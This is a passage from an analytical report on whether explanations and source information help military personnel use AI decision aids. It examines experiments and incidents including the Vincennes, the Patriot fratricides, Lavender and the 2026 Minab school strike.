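The experiment did not vary explanations. Participants received an identification of the plane and a sentence about testing, but were not told which feature of the plane had led to the identification. The results therefore provide a baseline for how cadets treat unexplained advice. They also give another reason not to infer behaviour from attitudes. Cadets and the public had almost the same average score on a questionnaire about trust in AI (0.61 and 0.59), yet the public followed wrong advice about twice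 as often.

### Decisions to shoot or strike

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues also tested unexplained AI output in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* (2024). Eighty-one trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy watched short films of a stranger approaching friendly soldiers and decided whether to shoot. The stranger might be carrying a rifle or a camera, for example. Some films had labels like those that object-recognition software produces, and some of the labels were wrong.

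Neither right nor wrong labels had a statistically significant effect on whether the trainees decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues had told the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels. The trainees could also see the object for themselves, so a label such as "rifle" added little. An officer who receives advice about a bridge 40 kilometres away can't check the advice that way. With 81 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

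The study most relevant to explanations is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), for which Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system used to recommend targets and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the participants were averse to the AI's advice, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding "explainable AI" features reduced the aversion and led them to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

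*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI. More detailed information eliminated this gap. The team found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

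This is good evidence that what appears on the screen can change how military personnel respond to an AI, but much weaker evidence that their decisions improve. Suppose that, out of 100 proposed strikes, officers approve 60 on human advice and 45 on an AI's advice, and that explanations raise the second figure to 60. The gap between human and AI advice disappears whether or not the additional 15 strikes should have been approved. The explanations have corrected an unjustified reluctance if the targets are enemy positions, but have helped to get people killed if the targets are civilian buildings that the AI mistook for enemy positions.

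For the same reason, comparing human and AI advice cannot rule out over-reliance. Officers may approve too many of the strikes recommended by either source, even if they approve fewer of the AI's. To detect over-reliance, researchers would have to include recommendations they knew were wrong and count how many officers approved them.

The additional detail may also have served as evidence rather than as an explanation of the AI. An officer who sees several independent reports about a building has more reason to believe the enemy is using it, and less reason to care whether a person or a program collected the reports.

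### Accepting a system and being justified in relying on it

A survey can record only how people respond to what they are shown. Suppose two planning aids have the same screen, the same description of their testing and equally fluent explanations, but one chooses the right road 95 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. Officers who read about them in a survey will rate them the same because they see no difference between them. Yet an officer who is right 70 per cent of the time alone should usually follow the first aid and not the second. Surveying more officers would not reveal the difference in accuracy, which lies in the aids' track records.

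The officers' requests can still be reasonable. Those who want a system tested are asking for the evidence that would distinguish the two aids. Those who want to understand its logic may hope to recognise situations that the tests did not cover. An article from the US Army War College argues that the need to understand a system's logic is greatest in planning, because data quality, validation and calibration help least when software generates plans or predictions. They are good grounds for trusting software that describes the present, such as the state of a unit's supplies. Officers may therefore want explanations most for the recommendations that are hardest to check.

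Explanations may not meet that need. On Bansal and colleagues' logic questions, explanations made the AI's help seem more useful but did not make people detectably more accurate. Officers could similarly be satisfied with the explanations they asked for without becoming any better at spotting a bad plan. Surveys are still useful to an army that is choosing software, because even a good system doesn't help if officers ignore it. They can show what would stop people from using the system, and the army can then test whether removing that obstacle leads to better decisions.

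The West Point task would suit such a test, because every plane has a known identity. Researchers could add a reason to half of the AI's recommendations, such as "enemy, because the wing tips are square". When the advice was wrong, some reasons would misdescribe the wing tips, and others would describe them correctly but draw the wrong conclusion. Cadets could catch the first kind of error by looking at the picture and the second by checking the identification guide. If cadets liked the reasons but followed wrong advice as often with them as without them, the fact that officers say they want explanations would be a poor guide to what helps them decide.

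## Reports from military operations

Armed forces relied on computerised decision aids in combat long before language models existed, and some of the errors that followed killed people. Official inquiries describe in detail how an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and how Patriot missile batteries fired on allied jets in 2003. Most of the evidence about Israel's targeting software in Gaza and the American strike on a school in Iran in 2026 comes from journalists quoting unnamed sources.

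### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that civilian and military aircraft shared. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the Airbus, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis combat system tracked the aircraft and displayed its position, speed and altitude, along with replies from its transponder, a radio device that identifies aircraft. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and sending a code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The data that US Navy investigators recovered showed it climbing steadily and sending a civilian code. The investigators concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted the crew's reading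 of the data.

Aegis displayed measurements but could not tell one type of aircraft from another, so people had to work out what an aircraft was. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and that the crew rejected this output, but the crew had no such identification to reject. The case is therefore better evidence that people under stress misread data than that they distrust recommendations.

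Aegis had made no recommendation to explain, but clearer data might have helped. The screens gave altitude as a number without showing whether it was rising, so operators had to compare successive readings during a battle. The investigators thought the military code might have come from another aircraft on the ground, because an operator had left the identification equipment set to the area around the airport. If the screen had shown where each reply came from, someone might have noticed that this one came from Bandar Abbas rather than the approaching aircraft.

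### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air-defence battery near the Kuwaiti border tracked a British Tornado jet returning to base. The software classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew believed they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen. In early April, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile.

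Britain's Ministry of Defence investigated the loss of the Tornado. The battery had received no friendly identification signal from the jet, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They had trained to recognise generic threats but not false alarms. Their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked wider information about what was in the air. The inquiry also found that the software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world instead of only those Iraq was likely to have.

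If the screen had also shown a reason, such as "fast, descending towards you, no friendly reply", every part of it would have been true, and the crew would have felt surer about firing. The fault lay in the criteria, and listing the criteria an aircraft meets doesn't show whether they are sound. A link to the wider air picture would have been more useful because it could have shown a British jet on its way home. Waiting might also have worked, since the inquiry thought the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

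The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operators had trained to trust the software. It also noted that allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units, so the radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. With so many observations, even a very rare error makes warnings unreliable. For example, suppose the radars track friendly aircraft two million times and the software mistakes one in 500,000 for a missile, while the enemy fires ten real missiles and the software recognises them all. Four of the 14 missile warnings are then false. A crew who knew only that the software almost never mistook an aircraft for a missile would not expect more than a quarter of its warnings to be false.

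### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on a program called Lavender, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group and marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. A check of a sample had found it about 90 per cent accurate. According to the officers, the army did not require reviewers to find out why the program had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One described spending 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was male. Abraham had earlier reported on Gospel, a program that recommends buildings to strike.

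The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts examined each target independently. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin, think the story that targets were reviewed in seconds is probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected how much confidence commanders required before accepting a target. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, nevertheless links inaccurate AI-generated intelligence about militants' identity and location to Israeli strikes that killed scores of civilians. Nobody outside the Israeli military can check how long reviewers took or what they saw.

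Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked a person who was using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. If they are right, showing reviewers the reason for each recommendation might have exposed some of the errors. A reviewer who saw "phone linked to a Hamas member" and the date of that link, instead of only a score, could have asked whether the phone had changed hands, but could not have found out in 20 seconds.

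If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders made the main decision earlier, when they chose a threshold. Commanders who accept 1,000 names at 90 per cent accuracy should expect about 100 of them to be wrong. Explanations reduce that number only if they help reviewers find the wrong names.

### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Just Security, a law and policy forum, notes that munitions experts found fragments consistent with a Tomahawk, a missile that only the United States is known to operate in this war. A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults among the dead, while Bloomberg counted at least 123 children.

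The school building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. The New York Times (2026) reported that the school was fenced off from the compound between 2013 and 2016. Satellite images also showed three public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building a military target when it passed the information to Central Command, the headquarters running the war. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that an analyst had recorded the changes in 2019, but that the note went unseen because the military's systems were not connected.

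Central Command used Palantir's Maven Smart System. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* includes a description of the system by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. He said Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions to use. A course of action can be well planned even if the target is a school, because it specifies how to strike, not whether the building is military.

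Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven at the time, and The Decoder cites earlier reports that it suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. No published account appears to show what Maven's users saw about the building, or whether the screen gave reasons or sources.

Accounts of who was at fault differ. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people for the strike. It adds that reviewers who had only the old information, and did not compare old and new satellite photographs, would have had little reason to doubt the target. CNN later reported that senior commanders did have a reason to doubt it. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts about outdated intelligence,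 and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts may be true if the warnings reached commanders but not the people reviewing individual targets.

In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon inquiry. Erfan Media's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter's summary, reports that investigators blamed outdated intelligence and imagery, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official had reviewed the site. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

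Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a feature to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. Erfan Media treats the addition as an implicit admission. The feature shows that such a check was technically possible, but not that Palantir had previously promised one.

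These staff members reportedly assumed that the software was doing a check that nobody had assigned to it, so the absence of a warning seemed to confirm that the record was sound. Experiments rarely measure this form of over-reliance, which does not necessarily involve following a bad recommendation that the user could have examined. A notice saying "Maven has not checked the age of this intelligence" would have corrected the assumption, but an explanation of how Maven matched targets to weapons would not.

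### Showing the source instead of the reasoning

Suppose a program recommends striking a compound and explains that the target database lists it as a naval base, but the record is wrong. The explanation could be faithful to the program's reasoning without revealing the error. A language model could write three more paragraphs on the base's military importance, all derived from the same record. An officer could learn that the intelligence is ten years old from a single line giving its source and the date it was last checked. Users need to see that line whether the program reasons well or badly.

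Even a date would not have revealed the analyst's 2019 note, because it was in another system. Finding it required searching for evidence that contradicted the record. A program that cites only the documents it used cannot point users to a document it did not have.

Warnings about old records also have to be specific enough to act on. Common Dreams, relaying CNN's report, describes messages to senior officials about the outdated intelligence behind the target list. A warning about a whole list does not show which targets are wrong. Suppose a list has 1,000 targets, four of which have become civilian buildings, and an analyst needs half an hour to recheck each site. One system flags every record over five years old. Another gives more specific warnings by comparing recent satellite images with older ones and flagging sites with new walls, entrances or playgrounds.

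| | Flag for old records | Flag for visible changes |
|---|---|---|
| Targets flagged | 400 | 20 |
| Flagged targets that are now civilian | 4 | 4 |
| Chance that a flagged target is civilian | 1% | 20% |
| Analyst hours to recheck them all | 200 | 10 |

Both systems flag all four mistakes, but commanders in a hurry are much more likely to bypass the first system. Their hurry would not excuse them, because if there is no time to recheck 400 targets before the opening strikes, they can leave those targets until later.

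### The Pentagon's inquiry

*US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a July CNN report by Cohen, says the military established within a week that the United States was responsible for the strike. Analysts would normally then have reviewed all the relevant intelligence, but by early July nobody had ordered that review. A US official told CNN that a separate, independent investigation was meant to replace it. Members of Congress said the investigating officer had submitted a first report to Central Command in April. The official attributed the delay since then to the need to examine failures that went back years.

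The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that Central Command, citing the investigation, declined to comment on whether AI played a role. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation.

At a congressional hearing in Washington on 16 September, critics of AI targeting warned that human approval might not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The reports on Minab fit this warning, since people approved the strike without catching the error. The reports do not show that people working more slowly from the same record would have caught it.

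### Legal duties in an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Article 52 requires them to presume that a school is civilian if there is doubt. The United States and Israel have not ratified the protocol, but the US military accepts a duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

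People have a duty to verify targets, and an explanation cannot do the verifying for them. An officer verifies a target by checking evidence such as a recent photograph of the building, not by reading a well-written reason for the strike. How much checking is feasible depends partly on the time available. The Patriot crew had a minute and the crew of the Vincennes had seven, but the compound in Minab was a fixed site, and The New Arab reports that it had been in the database for well over ten years.

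Hudson argues in Foreign Policy in Focus that if an AI-enabled process rewards speed and so makes verification harder, the military is failing to meet an existing duty. When software saves hours on matching weapons to targets, commanders could spend those hours checking the targets, but at Minab they reportedly used the time to strike more targets.

Erfan Media reports that the UN believes the strike likely meets the legal definition of a war crime. Whether an error is a crime depends partly on what those responsible knew, so it is important to establish who saw the warnings.

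*The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) explains that in British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser addresses whether forces could lawfully strike a target, while a policy adviser addresses whether they should. A lawful strike can still be a mistake, because it may lose an ally's support or turn local people against the force that carried it out. A program that explains only why a target is military doesn't address whether forces should strike it.

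### US policy on traceability and human judgment

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020. One of them, that AI should be "traceable", means that the relevant staff should understand the technology and be able to audit its methods, data sources and documentation. This is closer to requiring a source and a date than a reason for each recommendation.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must also be able to understand a weapon's controls and displays. The directive largely does not cover software that proposes a target for people to strike with an ordinary missile.

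An international declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, covers such software but is not legally binding. According to Kahn and colleagues, it urges states to train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias.

Traceability has been hard to achieve. Airwars, which monitors civilian casualties, investigated the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by an American airstrike in Iraq in February 2024. A senior US official said at the time the strikes had used AI targeting. The military now says it cannot tell whether specific strikes relied on machine learning. If that is true, it cannot audit AI's role in any of them.

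In 2026 the Pentagon pushed to adopt AI faster. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy directing officials to write "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services. Such terms govern what the military may use a model for, but they do not ensure that an officer can see where a recommendation came from. In June the Pentagon launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" when it announced the program.

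### Advice on use and testing

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, advises commanders to ask whether they understand what a decision aid is for, whether its data support its conclusions, and how people and the software will behave together. It warns that language models can invent justifications and make users more willing to accept wrong recommendations. It also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions of human behaviour, which lack good models and data.

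CSET recommends that commanders decide in advance when and where their forces may use an aid, and that operators of lethal systems pass an examination. It also recommends that units renew their certification regularly, appoint an officer responsible for AI and record errors. Most of this advice concerns the software and its users, so a unit could follow it and still strike a school because of an outdated record. The advice to set criteria for use would help most if those criteria also covered the data, for example by barring the aid from proposing any target that nobody has rechecked within a year.

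Testing has become harder as decision aids turn into agents that choose their own sources and tools. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviews 240 documented testing practices and identifies eight assumptions behind them, all of which agents weaken. One is that the system in the field is the same one that testers examined, but an agent with a memory changes as it works, even if nobody updates it. Another is that testers can specify the inputs, but an agent may consult a database that did not exist during the test.

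An AI system's tests may meet every formal requirement without justifying confidence in the system once it is fielded. Richard and colleagues locate the weakness in the argument that the test results apply in the field. Test results can go out of date even if conditions stay the same, because the system itself can change. For example, a convoy aid might pass its tests in May, but by August have stored notes from 60 operations and begun consulting a new weather service. The May results would then describe a somewhat different system.

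They recommend making narrower claims and continuing to test them. For example, an army might claim only that the aid reliably plans routes on mapped roads for convoys of up to 40 trucks, and set an expiry date for that claim. They also advise naming someone to take responsibility for the remaining uncertainty. They did not assess whether people can supervise such systems, but they warn that having an operator present does not by itself amount to oversight.

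### What case reports cannot show

What officers saw on their screens in Gaza and at Central Command is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether an explanation was missing, misleading or ignored. The people who talk to journalists also have their own interests, and may blame the software to protect commanders, or blame commanders to protect the software or an intelligence agency.

Reporters and investigators look into disasters. They are unlikely to cover an officer who notices an old date on a target record and calls off the strike, or one who avoids a mistake because of a correct warning. These four failures are therefore almost no evidence of how often explanations or sources help.

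There is no comparison group either. Serious targeting errors happened before the war in Iran. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, notes that an American strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan killed at least 42 people in 2015, and that another killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. Counting errors would not show whether AI has made each strike more likely to go wrong, because AI also changes the number of strikes. If strikes rose from 100 to 1,000 a day while the error rate fell from 1 per cent to 0.3 per cent, wrongful strikes would still rise from one a day to three.
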